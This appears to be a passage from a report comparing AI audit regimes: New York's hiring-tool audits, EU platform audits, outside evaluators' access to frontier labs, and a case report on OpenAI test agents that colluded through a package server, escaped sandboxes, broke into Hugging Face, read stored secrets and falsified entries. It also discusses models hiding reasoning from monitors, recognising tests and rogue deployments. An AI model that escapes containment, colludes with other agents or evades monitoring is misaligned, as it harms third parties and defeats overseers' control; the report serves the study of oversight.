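In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective" and found that 75% of test calls about the law went to the wrong place. The department had checked 32 companies and found one that was not complying. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. They used public websites, so the department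 had missed these cases through lack of effort or expertise, not lack of access. The staff could call the violations only "potential" because they could not see inside the companies either.

DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the review covered July 2023 to June 2025 and that the department has agreed to adopt most of its recommendations. DCI performs these audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement. It also performed all the audits in which Gerchick and colleagues found duplicated results. Better enforcement should lead more employers to publish audit reports, but it will not improve the evidence in them unless the city also changes what auditors can obtain from vendors.

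### What the EU's auditors may demand

The EU's Digital Services Act covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission, the EU's executive, designates each one by name and announced the first 19 in April 2023. Designated companies must assess each year whether their services create "systemic risks", such as the spread of illegal content, damage to elections or harm to children, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. They also have more specific duties, such as keeping a public archive of advertisements and handling users' complaints.

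Article 37 of the Act requires an independent audit of all these duties at least once a year, at the platform's expense. The platform must give its auditors access to "all relevant data and premises" and answer their oral and written questions. It must not obstruct the audit or try to influence it improperly. Auditors therefore have a right to what is known in AI auditing as outside-the-box evidence, and potentially to much of what is inside the algorithms.

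The word "relevant" is open to dispute, and *Access Denied* observes that the EU's audit provisions tend not to specify the form of access. The Commission addressed part of this criticism with a delegated regulation, which supplements the Act with more detailed rules and took effect in 2024. Before the audit, the platform must describe its internal controls, the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance, and its relevant algorithms and computer systems. The auditors may also question staff and run tests. They must gather enough evidence for "reasonable assurance", a term from financial auditing that means a high but not absolute level of confidence.

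An EU auditor who wants to know whether a video platform recommends diets to teenagers with eating disorders can ask for the platform's internal studies, question the engineers who tuned the recommendations and test the system with accounts that imitate teenage users. Whether she does so depends on her judgement, her budget and how she interprets the platform's duty to assess risks. A New York auditor in a comparable position, by contrast, could compute ratios from whatever table the vendor provided.

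The auditors reach a conclusion on each duty that is positive, positive with comments or negative, then give an overall opinion on the same scale. If they can't examine something or reach a conclusion, they must explain why, which amounts to a disclaimer of opinion on that point. Any overall opinion other than a plain "positive" must include recommendations and a timetable. The platform then has one month to adopt a report explaining how it will carry out the recommendations, or why it won't and what it will do instead. It must publish the audit and its response within three months of receiving the audit, but may remove confidential information first.

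| | New York's Local Law 144 | EU's Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must be audited | Employers that judge their tool to be covered | Platforms that the Commission designates |
| What the auditor may demand | Nothing from the vendor | Relevant data, premises and answers |
| What the audit covers | Impact ratios by sex and race | All the main duties, including risk assessment |
| Who chooses and pays the auditor | Usually the employer | The platform |
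| What follows a bad result | No required action | A response within a month |
| Maximum fine | $1,500 per violation per day | 6% of worldwide annual turnover |

### Auditors whom the platform chooses

The EU has stricter rules on independence than New York. An auditor can't sell the platform other services related to the subject of the audit in the 12 months before the audit or the 12 months after it. It can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row, and its fee can't depend on the result. These rules would exclude the New York auditors who also advise their clients on how to fix the tools they audit.

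But the platform still chooses its auditor and can choose another the next year. In the Gujarat experiment, auditors whom the factories chose and paid gave far too many clean reports despite their access. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* proposes grading an auditor's independence from the auditee on a scale from 0 to 3, with 3 reserved for auditors who have enforceable access rights and whom someone else appoints and pays. Auditors under the Digital Services Act have the access rights, but the platform appoints them, so they don't qualify for a 3. Under the proposal, an audit's overall grade is the lowest of its grades for the auditor, the technology and the evidence, so excellent evidence can't compensate for a compromised auditor.

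A platform that controls publication can also shape what the public learns from an auditor it hired. Raji and colleagues cite HireVue, whose audit by the consulting company ORCAA led to conflicting public accounts after HireVue controlled the release of the results. The EU reduces this danger by requiring publication and giving the Commission the full report, but what the public sees still depends on what the platform decides is confidential.

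The comparison with Gujarat has limits because global audit firms have reputations to protect, and the Commission can compare their reports with evidence from its own investigations. Small Indian audit firms faced almost no such checks. The Act also lets approved academic researchers request platform data to study systemic risks, so they may discover what an auditor missed. However, neither the Commission nor the researchers routinely repeat the auditor's tests, and it was repeated tests that exposed the false reports in Gujarat.

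### Early warning or paperwork

Platforms published the first audits in late November 2024. Negative overall opinions are a poor guide to what those audits achieved, because under the delegated regulation a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. A platform with 40 separate duties and a 95% chance of complying with each would have a 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%, chance of complying with all of them, so it would get a negative opinion about 87% of the time. The conclusions on individual duties are more informative, especially those on risk assessment.

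Some auditors in that first round gave no conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating. An auditor might understandably not want to prejudge a legal decision, but as a result the audits helped least where the Commission had the strongest suspicions. An access right could not change that, because the auditors were free to collect the evidence and chose not to give an opinion on it.

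The audits' timing also makes early warning unlikely. The first platforms had to comply from late August 2023, and the first audits mostly covered the following year. The public could not read about a problem from September 2023 until November 2024, more than 14 months later. The platform may have heard about it sooner from its auditors, and a problem in its procedures could still be harmful after 14 months. But for a feature that changes every few weeks, the published audit mostly describes how it used to work.

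Much of the work also involves checking documents and procedures. For a vague duty such as reducing systemic risk, the platform sets the benchmarks for judging its own compliance. Auditors can criticise these benchmarks, but they can more easily confirm that a platform followed its own process than show that the process missed something. A platform could complete all its risk assessments and still rate the wrong risks as serious.

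The Digital Services Act requires platforms to assess risks before launching a feature that is likely to have a critical impact on those risks. In spring 2024, TikTok launched an app called TikTok Lite in France and Spain that rewarded people for watching videos. The European Commission said TikTok had not assessed the risks beforehand, especially the risk of addiction among children, and opened proceedings in April. TikTok suspended the rewards within days and in August made a binding commitment to withdraw them from the EU.

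This is a good example of anticipatory risk management, since the Commission acted on the missing assessment without waiting for evidence that children had been harmed. The Commission was watching the market, whereas an annual audit would have reached the same conclusion months later. The case suggests that a duty to assess risks before launch may lead to earlier action than a right to inspect the records afterwards, provided somebody notices when a company skips the assessment.

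The evidence therefore supports only modest claims about the EU audits. They can show whether a platform has the controls it claims to have, and they force it to answer specific criticisms within a month. They may also lead a platform to examine its own risks more carefully because an outsider will read the assessment. But the audits are mostly retrospective, and a platform's promise to carry out a recommendation doesn't show that it would have ignored the problem without the audit. Showing that auditors prevented harm would require records of when they first raised a risk, when the platform first knew about it, and when it changed the product.

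### Why the comparison can't isolate access

EU auditors have stronger access rights and seem to produce more thorough audits, but the two systems also differ in many other ways. Perhaps the most important difference is that the Commission names the platforms that must be audited, so a missing report is a visible violation. In New York, employers decide whether the law covers them, and nobody can calculate what share of them comply. If New York gave its auditors every right in Article 37 but still left that decision to employers, it would probably still see few reports.

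The EU also places the duty on the company that builds and runs the system, which has the engineers, the data and the authority to change it. A New York employer may learn from its auditor that a tool is biased, but it can only stop using the tool or persuade the vendor to fix it. Where the duty falls therefore affects both the detection of problems and their repair, which is the last step from access to better risk management.

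Company size and penalties differ greatly between New York City and the European Union. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform with an annual turnover of €100 billion faces a maximum fine of €6 billion, so its managers have good reason to cooperate, and it can afford a large audit team. The Commission can also demand information and carry out inspections itself. In December 2025 it fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million for breaches that included its misleading verification badges. Even with its strong powers, the Commission took two years from opening the investigation to reach that decision.

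Finally, the New York audits calculate impact ratios, a narrow measure that two competent auditors should be able to compute identically from the same data, while the EU audits involve judgements such as whether a platform has properly assessed its effect on elections. If the auditors had complete data, the New York audits could be more reliable on their narrow question than the EU audits, but the EU audits can uncover kinds of risk that are outside the scope of the New York audits.

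A fairer test would vary auditors' access within one system. New York could, for instance, require a random half of vendors to give auditors complete applicant records, then compare their audit reports with those of the other vendors, although the city would first need authority over the vendors. *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how these tools affect employees. If the researchers also record what each auditor requested and what the vendor refused, they could at least measure how much evidence is missing.

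## What access outside evaluators of frontier models have had

Outsiders have mostly examined frontier models, the most capable AI models of the day, by private agreement with the companies that build them. The company invites an evaluator, negotiates the terms and can usually refuse particular requests. Much of what the public knows about these agreements comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests how capable and dangerous such models are. Many of METR's reviews compare a company's written claims with internal evidence, which is much of what an auditor does, although METR has in the past denied that it audits companies or holds them to account.

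### Two scales for comparing access

Brundage and colleagues describe the agreements between developers and outside evaluators as one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Developers can use these contracts to influence what evaluators assess, when they assess it and what they publish. In January 2026, two groups of researchers proposed scales that would make the agreements easier to compare.

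In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish three things an evaluator needs: access to the model, information about it, and time. They describe three access levels by the model access and information each one provides.

| Level | Model access | Information | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
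| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A model with a significant jump in capabilities |
| AL3 | White-box, including permission to train the model | Comprehensive | A step change in capabilities, or a release that depends on the result |

Time is often the scarcest of the three. Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even 160 person-hours, about a week's work for four people, was not enough for the auditors in the institute's sandbagging game.

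Charnock and colleagues expect that giving evaluators more access and time would reduce both missed dangers and exaggerated ones. Reducing exaggerated dangers should interest companies, since an evaluator who can't rerun a test may report a danger that isn't there.

Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much confidence they deserve rather than how much access the auditor had. The lowest of their four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1, matches the best practice of early 2026, and they recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI. At AAL-2, their near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4. Only an AAL-4 audit could rule out that the company had deceived the auditor about something important.

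This scale suggests how to treat a refusal. If a company turns down a request without good reason, the auditor has to take something on trust, so she should give the audit a lower level. An unjustified refusal would then count against the company. (Employees of METR and Apollo are among the paper's many authors, so some of them work for organisations whose audits it would grade.)

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

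METR has reviewed several of the risk reports in which Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The first review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), took about ten weeks. It covered "sabotage risk", the danger that a model acting on its own helps cause a later catastrophe, for instance by hiding a back door in code or corrupting its successors' training data.

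METR read the unredacted report, a draft critique by an internal Anthropic team, and sample data from earlier tests of the model's behaviour. It also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, including that nobody had trained the model to conceal an ability.

One of Anthropic's answers to METR turned out to be doubtful. Claude Opus 4, the main model in Anthropic's report, can write out its reasoning before it answers, and monitors can check this text for signs of bad intentions. Monitoring works less well if the developer has penalised suspicious reasoning during training, because the model may learn to leave it out. Anthropic first told METR that training had included a negligible amount of this. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

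Anthropic could have discovered this problem without METR. The case helps to explain how outsiders can reveal such problems by asking questions that make employees check their assumptions.

METR still had to accept a good deal of what Anthropic told it without checking. It could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had, in effect, gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. It also wanted to check for misrepresentations by interviewing employees who had not seen the company's checklist answers. Anthropic asked for volunteers, but METR had interviewed only one employee by the time it finished. If one in five of the relevant employees knew that an answer was wrong and would say so, one interview would have a 20% chance of exposing the error, and ten would have about an 89% chance.

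METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low, but it thought Anthropic was too confident about some of the reasons. The model might pursue bad goals without writing about them, and it might behave well in tests because it recognised them as tests. METR also recommended that Anthropic put more effort into recording incidents and share the records with reviewers, to make it more convincing when Anthropic says it found nothing concerning. Without such records, reviewers cannot read about near misses, even if they have full access.

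Anthropic made many changes in response to METR's review. An earlier version of the review listed 23 issues, 6 of them significant. The final version lists 12, 3 of them significant, and some of the 12 were new. Anthropic also published a summary of some redacted information that METR considered important to the argument. METR judged the remaining redactions reasonable.

METR was more critical of the evidence in 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. It again agreed that the risk was very low, but it knew of minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. It said its confidence depended partly on the public having already used the model for weeks without a major incident. That record is reassuring, but incidents reveal a risk only after it has led to harm, and nobody deciding whether to release the model could have had this evidence.

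In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on this evidence alone, but accepted it because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests.

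METR reviewed the original and a revised version of each of these two reports. For example, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers a version that Anthropic sent three weeks after the first. METR advises readers to use its reviews of the originals. This is sensible, because someone who saw only the corrected reports would not learn what the company had got wrong before an outsider objected.

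METR published two reviews of sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, based on very different access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relies only on the internal version of the report and describes itself as relatively lightweight. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026) also draws on extensive internal data. It agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models as of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The two reviews cover different risks, so comparing them can't show how much the extra access contributed.

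The private version of the August report was also less certain than the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in the public version that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, while a reader of the public version could reasonably have imagined a much lower number.

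### One report on four companies

When an outside evaluator reviews a company's own report, the company chooses the claims. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, METR chose the question itself. It asked Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI whether AI agents working inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission.

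Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw reasoning, along with a wide range of non-public information about how the company's staff used and monitored AI. This combines the model access of AL1 with roughly the information of AL2 on the scale of Charnock and colleagues.

METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them highly robust against the companies' countermeasures. It expected the robustness of such deployments to increase substantially within months.

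METR first wrote a private report for each company. The company then approved which of its non-public information could appear in the public report. The four companies saw a draft of the public report a week before publication but had no right to approve it. METR considers this an improvement on earlier agreements, which required it to submit some reports for approval.

METR let any company withdraw silently until the company had approved the release of some of its information. A company could therefore read an alarming private report about itself and leave without the public ever knowing that it had taken part. In the disclosure models, an audience can treat silence as a warning only if it knows which companies are silent. Readers of the *Frontier Risk Report* know that four companies stayed, but they can't know whether any others withdrew.

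METR describes other compromises. It challenged redactions only when it thought they mattered a lot, and some supporting details were removed without a note in the text. It left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that had little to do with its main question, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It says its work depends on good relationships with them. METR stands by its conclusions, and the companies might well have refused to join a pilot on stricter terms. Still, these choices would make it hard for a reader to tell which companies were more careful.

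### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside an AI company with access close to an employee's. Anthropic announced the first arrangement on 18 September, with the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that such evaluators can watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about it and talk directly to staff. It adds that no standards yet exist for what they should see or how they should report it.

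In October, Anthropic extended similar access to METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company gave six METR employees workspace and equipment. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it gave this access because it can't publish all the material relevant to its safety work, since some would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can examine this material and give the public their reasoned conclusions.

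METR had already been working at Anthropic since August on the narrower question of how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, or roughly 1,100 hours, with about fifteen staff interviews. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it.

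Brinsa reports that METR got more access than it had expected, including benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal training data. METR neither asked to use the unreleased models nor was allowed to. It had extensive outside-the-box access but no new access to the models, a combination that none of AL1, AL2 or AL3 describes well. Anthropic could decline individual requests, so METR did not have an access right in the sense used here.

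One of the most useful records was the date each model became available to most employees. Employees can use a model to help build its successor long before the public hears of the model, and evaluators could not learn when that use began by testing a released product.

OpenAI's arrangements with four organisations followed on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms for Apollo, METR and Goodfire, a company that analyses the internal workings of models. The fourth is Transluce, a non-profit research lab. OpenAI gives each assessor the access its evaluation needs, which may include source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different stages of training).

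Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. They will examine four claims, including that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions and that no model has attempted this during internal use. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. METR can set its own priorities and sample checkpoints and monitoring records, but only within that run.

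Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised. An evaluator with an employee's access might come across things she wasn't looking for, such as an engineer's memo about a problem in another training run, through a search or in conversation. If she were given only what her project needs, she would have to know enough to ask for the memo. However, OpenAI's narrower terms do include the checkpoints and training records of a frontier model, which METR's earlier reviews of Anthropic's reports mostly lacked.

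### What evaluators may publish

The companies also made promises about publication. Anthropic's chief executive said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. In October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, citing two people familiar with the talks. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), Anthropic responded by acknowledging that it approved reports from new evaluators, and OpenAI defended redactions as a way to protect confidential information.

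Reuters reports that the companies worried about their trade secrets leaking, especially to rivals through the evaluators. They discussed having employees observe the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. An observer might prevent leaks, but staff would presumably speak less frankly with an observer present.

The fear of leaks has some basis, because the same few organisations work with several competing companies. METR (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a code name. METR nevertheless had two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other they probed its public systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

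The terms that companies and evaluators have actually agreed vary considerably.

| Work | Company's control over publication | Result |
|---|---|---|
| METR's 2025 sabotage review | Anthropic reviewed the text, on the understanding that it was checking for leaks | No changes required |
| Jurkovic and colleagues, October 2026 | Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part | No redactions, minor changes after feedback |
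| METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, May 2026 | Companies approved their own non-public information but not the report | Some details removed without a note |
| METR's assessment of research at Anthropic, November 2026 | Anthropic could redact any non-public information | Most of the key evidence removed, with a public notice |
| Apollo at OpenAI, from November 2026 | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Reports still to come |

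Anthropic's strongest formal power was a veto over the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, from which it removed nothing. It had less power over METR's review in November but removed a great deal, probably because that review depended on confidential information and the earlier one contained little. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Deeper access can therefore give evaluators better grounds for their conclusions while leaving the public less able to check them.

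In this case, the evidence was often information the company had reason to keep secret. Anyone trying to judge how fast a company is improving its models, whether an evaluator or a competitor, needs its internal scores and training data. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

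METR could tell readers where a redaction mattered to its conclusions. This right is valuable because it lets readers distinguish a finding with hidden support from one with none. But it can't replace a repeat check like those in Gujarat, and a second team could redo METR's assessment only if Anthropic gave it the same records. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, similarly said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

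An unusual rule in OpenAI's agreement with Apollo bars Apollo from publishing information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that her team had switched off a monitoring system for a week, Apollo could publish this if it found the gap in the logs. Otherwise, it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited its conclusions, but could not repeat what the engineer had said.

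The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes, and an attestation puts the company on record, which a conversation doesn't. However, interviews are most useful for learning what the company never wrote down, and the rule lets OpenAI keep that information out of a report. An engineer may also hesitate to speak if she expects Apollo to ask her employer to confirm her account, even without naming her.

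### Who chooses and pays the evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, which experts see as a threat to independence, Reuters reports. Anthropic says that evaluators need expertise in how tests of frontier models can go wrong, for instance when a model only pretends to share its developer's aims. Few organisations have that expertise, so even a neutral body would probably choose from many of the same ones, though it could also send an evaluator the company disliked.

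Anthropic pays Accenture for its work. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic acknowledged when it announced this that pooled or government funding would be better. Gujarat's experimental system used a central pool. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Even if Anthropic's whole share went to Accenture, $200 million a year would be a tiny part of Accenture's revenue of about $70 billion, but it could be a large part of the income of Faculty, the specialist AI business that leads the work. Accenture also earns money by helping clients adopt AI, so it benefits when they trust the technology.

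METR took no money from Anthropic for its assessment, although it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis. METR's *Updates* reports that it raised commitments of around $71 million from other sources in six months of 2026. It still made the compromises in its *Frontier Risk Report* because it needed the companies to keep cooperating. An evaluator that doesn't need a company's money may still need its permission to return. A central fund would not solve that problem, but a guaranteed right of access would, because the company could no longer punish an evaluator for an unwelcome report by refusing its next request.

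Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a press report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Such an adviser may do more for safety than a detached critic, but outsiders should give its approval less weight.

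### Effects before release and during training

A review helps anticipatory risk management most when it changes what a company does before releasing a model or during training. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports mostly came too late for that. Opus 4 had been on sale for five months when METR published its first review. The review of the July 2026 models appeared in early November, about 113 days later, which is roughly the usual gap between major models. Anthropic would have heard METR's criticisms before the public did, but the changes on record are mainly to its reports.

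The 2025 review came closest to changing how models are trained. METR had originally recommended that Anthropic avoid unnecessary pressure on its models' written reasoning, and by the final version Anthropic had suggested steps toward this for future models. Anthropic looked into the matter because METR had asked about it, so the checklist was partly responsible.

Evaluations before release have a better chance of affecting a launch, though they may not change it. METR has evaluated several models before release, including GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (mentioned in a progress report, METR 2025) and, in 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. METR gave OpenAI an interim report on GPT-5 on 1 August 2025, six days before the model's release. Sato, a METR employee, later listed what METR had redacted from its published report, including some context around the interim report, and said that none of the redactions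 affected METR's conclusions. The redactions could still have removed details that would help outsiders judge whether OpenAI acted on the interim report.

The clearest known examples of flaws being fixed early still come from the British and American government tests that Brundage and colleagues describe. METR has also found flaws early. In 2026, after about three weeks of work at each company, its staff found new vulnerabilities in the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents. Outsiders could hardly have found them without access to internal systems. By contrast, METR could begin investigating the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents only after it had happened.

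The reviews also don't show whether Anthropic would delay a profitable model because an outsider objected. In both sabotage reviews and both reviews of automated research, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low. It criticised the evidence, sometimes severely, but never told Anthropic that a model was too dangerous to release or keep using. The agreements don't require Anthropic to delay a model if METR objects, and no regulator backed METR as one backed the auditors in Gujarat.

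OpenAI's new assessments may provide better evidence because they cover training as well as finished models. Goodfire reports its findings directly to researchers who could change a training run in progress, and METR can sample checkpoints from before training was complete. If Apollo's work takes the planned four months, it should end around March 2027.

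## Case report: the investigation of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. On 26 August, OpenAI published a detailed report on the incident, and three outside researchers published another. Readers can use the two reports to compare what OpenAI's records contained, when its staff noticed the signs, and what outsiders found once they could read the records.

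The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the agents' full ability. It ran the agents in sandboxes, closed environments meant to keep them off the internet, and they were supposed to work separately. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged messages anyway and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI reports that agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials and copied four private code repositories.

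Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible to solve honestly, which gave them a reason to look for ways to cheat. By OpenAI's count, no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

### What OpenAI's staff saw beforehand

The agents communicated through Artifactory, a program that supplied them with software packages. OpenAI's records show that agents had begun using it in unintended ways almost three months before the break-in, which started on 11 July.

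| Date in 2026 | Sign | Who noticed at the time | Days before the break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 April | An agent writes a file to Artifactory | Nobody, as far as OpenAI reports | 82 |
| 12 May | An agent leaves a message there asking others for a file | Nobody, as far as OpenAI reports | 60 |
| 26 May | Agents get onto the internet through Artifactory | An internal team, at around this time, sees an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access | 46 |
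| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert | On-call staff, who let the test continue | 14 |
| 5 July | Agents turn out to have taken administrator control of Artifactory | Incident responders, after the program crashes | 6 |

Because nobody prevented this attack, the actual lead times are known to be 46 days from the internal team's observation and 14 days from the alert. The signs also concerned the hazard that led to the attack, unlike BP's injury figures at Texas City, which did not track the explosion hazard. In May, staff saw agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission, and in July the agents did both to attack Hugging Face.

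OpenAI responded to some of these signs. On 27 June, responders traced the alert to ExploitGym agents that were using the message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. After the crash, OpenAI took Artifactory offline, rebuilt it, blocked the flaws it had found and told Artifactory's maker about the vulnerability. It resumed testing on 7 July. The next day, agents found another way to leave messages and regained internet access.

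OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents didn't know about the message board at that point, or didn't grasp its significance. The company seems to have treated the problem as a fault in one program. It repaired that fault but didn't address the agents' tendency to look for a way around whatever was blocking them.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data were affected. On 19 July, another alert led OpenAI to investigate unusual activity in its systems, and on 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. That was nine days after the break-in began and seven days after it ended. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

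On 28 July, OpenAI further disclosed that its models had compromised accounts on other companies' platforms (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). At a security conference on 5 August, it described the agents' activity in May, and its report of 26 August described what its staff had seen in May and June. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* concludes from that report that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

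### The terms of the outside inquiry

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and spent six days on its premises over three visits. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the data.

The agreement set seven questions for the researchers: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they collaborated, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself contributed.

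METR had published its own outline for such investigations the day before. The outline included three topics that this inquiry left out: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour had arisen in training. The Decoder reports that METR thought a full investigation could take weeks or months. It would require complete transcripts, interviews with staff and the ability to run every model involved.

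The three researchers spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and eventually received nearly complete transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. But they could not run the unreleased model that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This may well have been a sensible precaution, but it ruled out experiments on why the agents behaved as they did. The outsiders also couldn't search OpenAI's systems directly and had to request data sets, which OpenAI's staff then put together.

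OpenAI also set the dates of the inquiry, 26 June to 13 July. Nearly all the records came from 7 July onwards, and the researchers saw only one transcript from before 6 July. The inquiry did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation, its planned repairs or the earlier episodes in training.

On 19 July, agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. *Anthropic isn’t talking in that much detail in public* describes this episode as far more serious than the attack on Hugging Face. Outsiders have only OpenAI's account of it.

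OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the inquiry. The researchers' private report had more than a hundred verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public report, so the researchers paraphrased others. They say OpenAI removed nothing else that mattered to their conclusions, except what they note in the text. Readers lost much less evidence here than in November, when METR published its embedded evaluation at Anthropic without most of the key evidence. The inquiry's narrow scope probably limited what the public could learn more than the redactions did.

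Wijk and colleagues also knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. They say this affected some of their decisions about drafting, editing and redactions, but they stand by their conclusions.

### How the findings changed with the records

OpenAI originally planned a single two-day visit. It invited the researchers back twice, after they explained what they couldn't establish from the records they had.

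| Visit | Transcripts | Share of relevant activity covered | State of the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30–31 July | About 80, then about 285 | Unknown | No confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | About 30% | A better grasp of the agents' reasoning, but not of how well they coordinated |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | Over 90% | A chronology of joint projects, and the discovery of falsified entries |

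The researchers also received a copy of the message board, which had about 1.2 million entries, but only late on the last day of their first visit. Most entries were fragments of about 6,000 files, and around 63,000 were separate messages.

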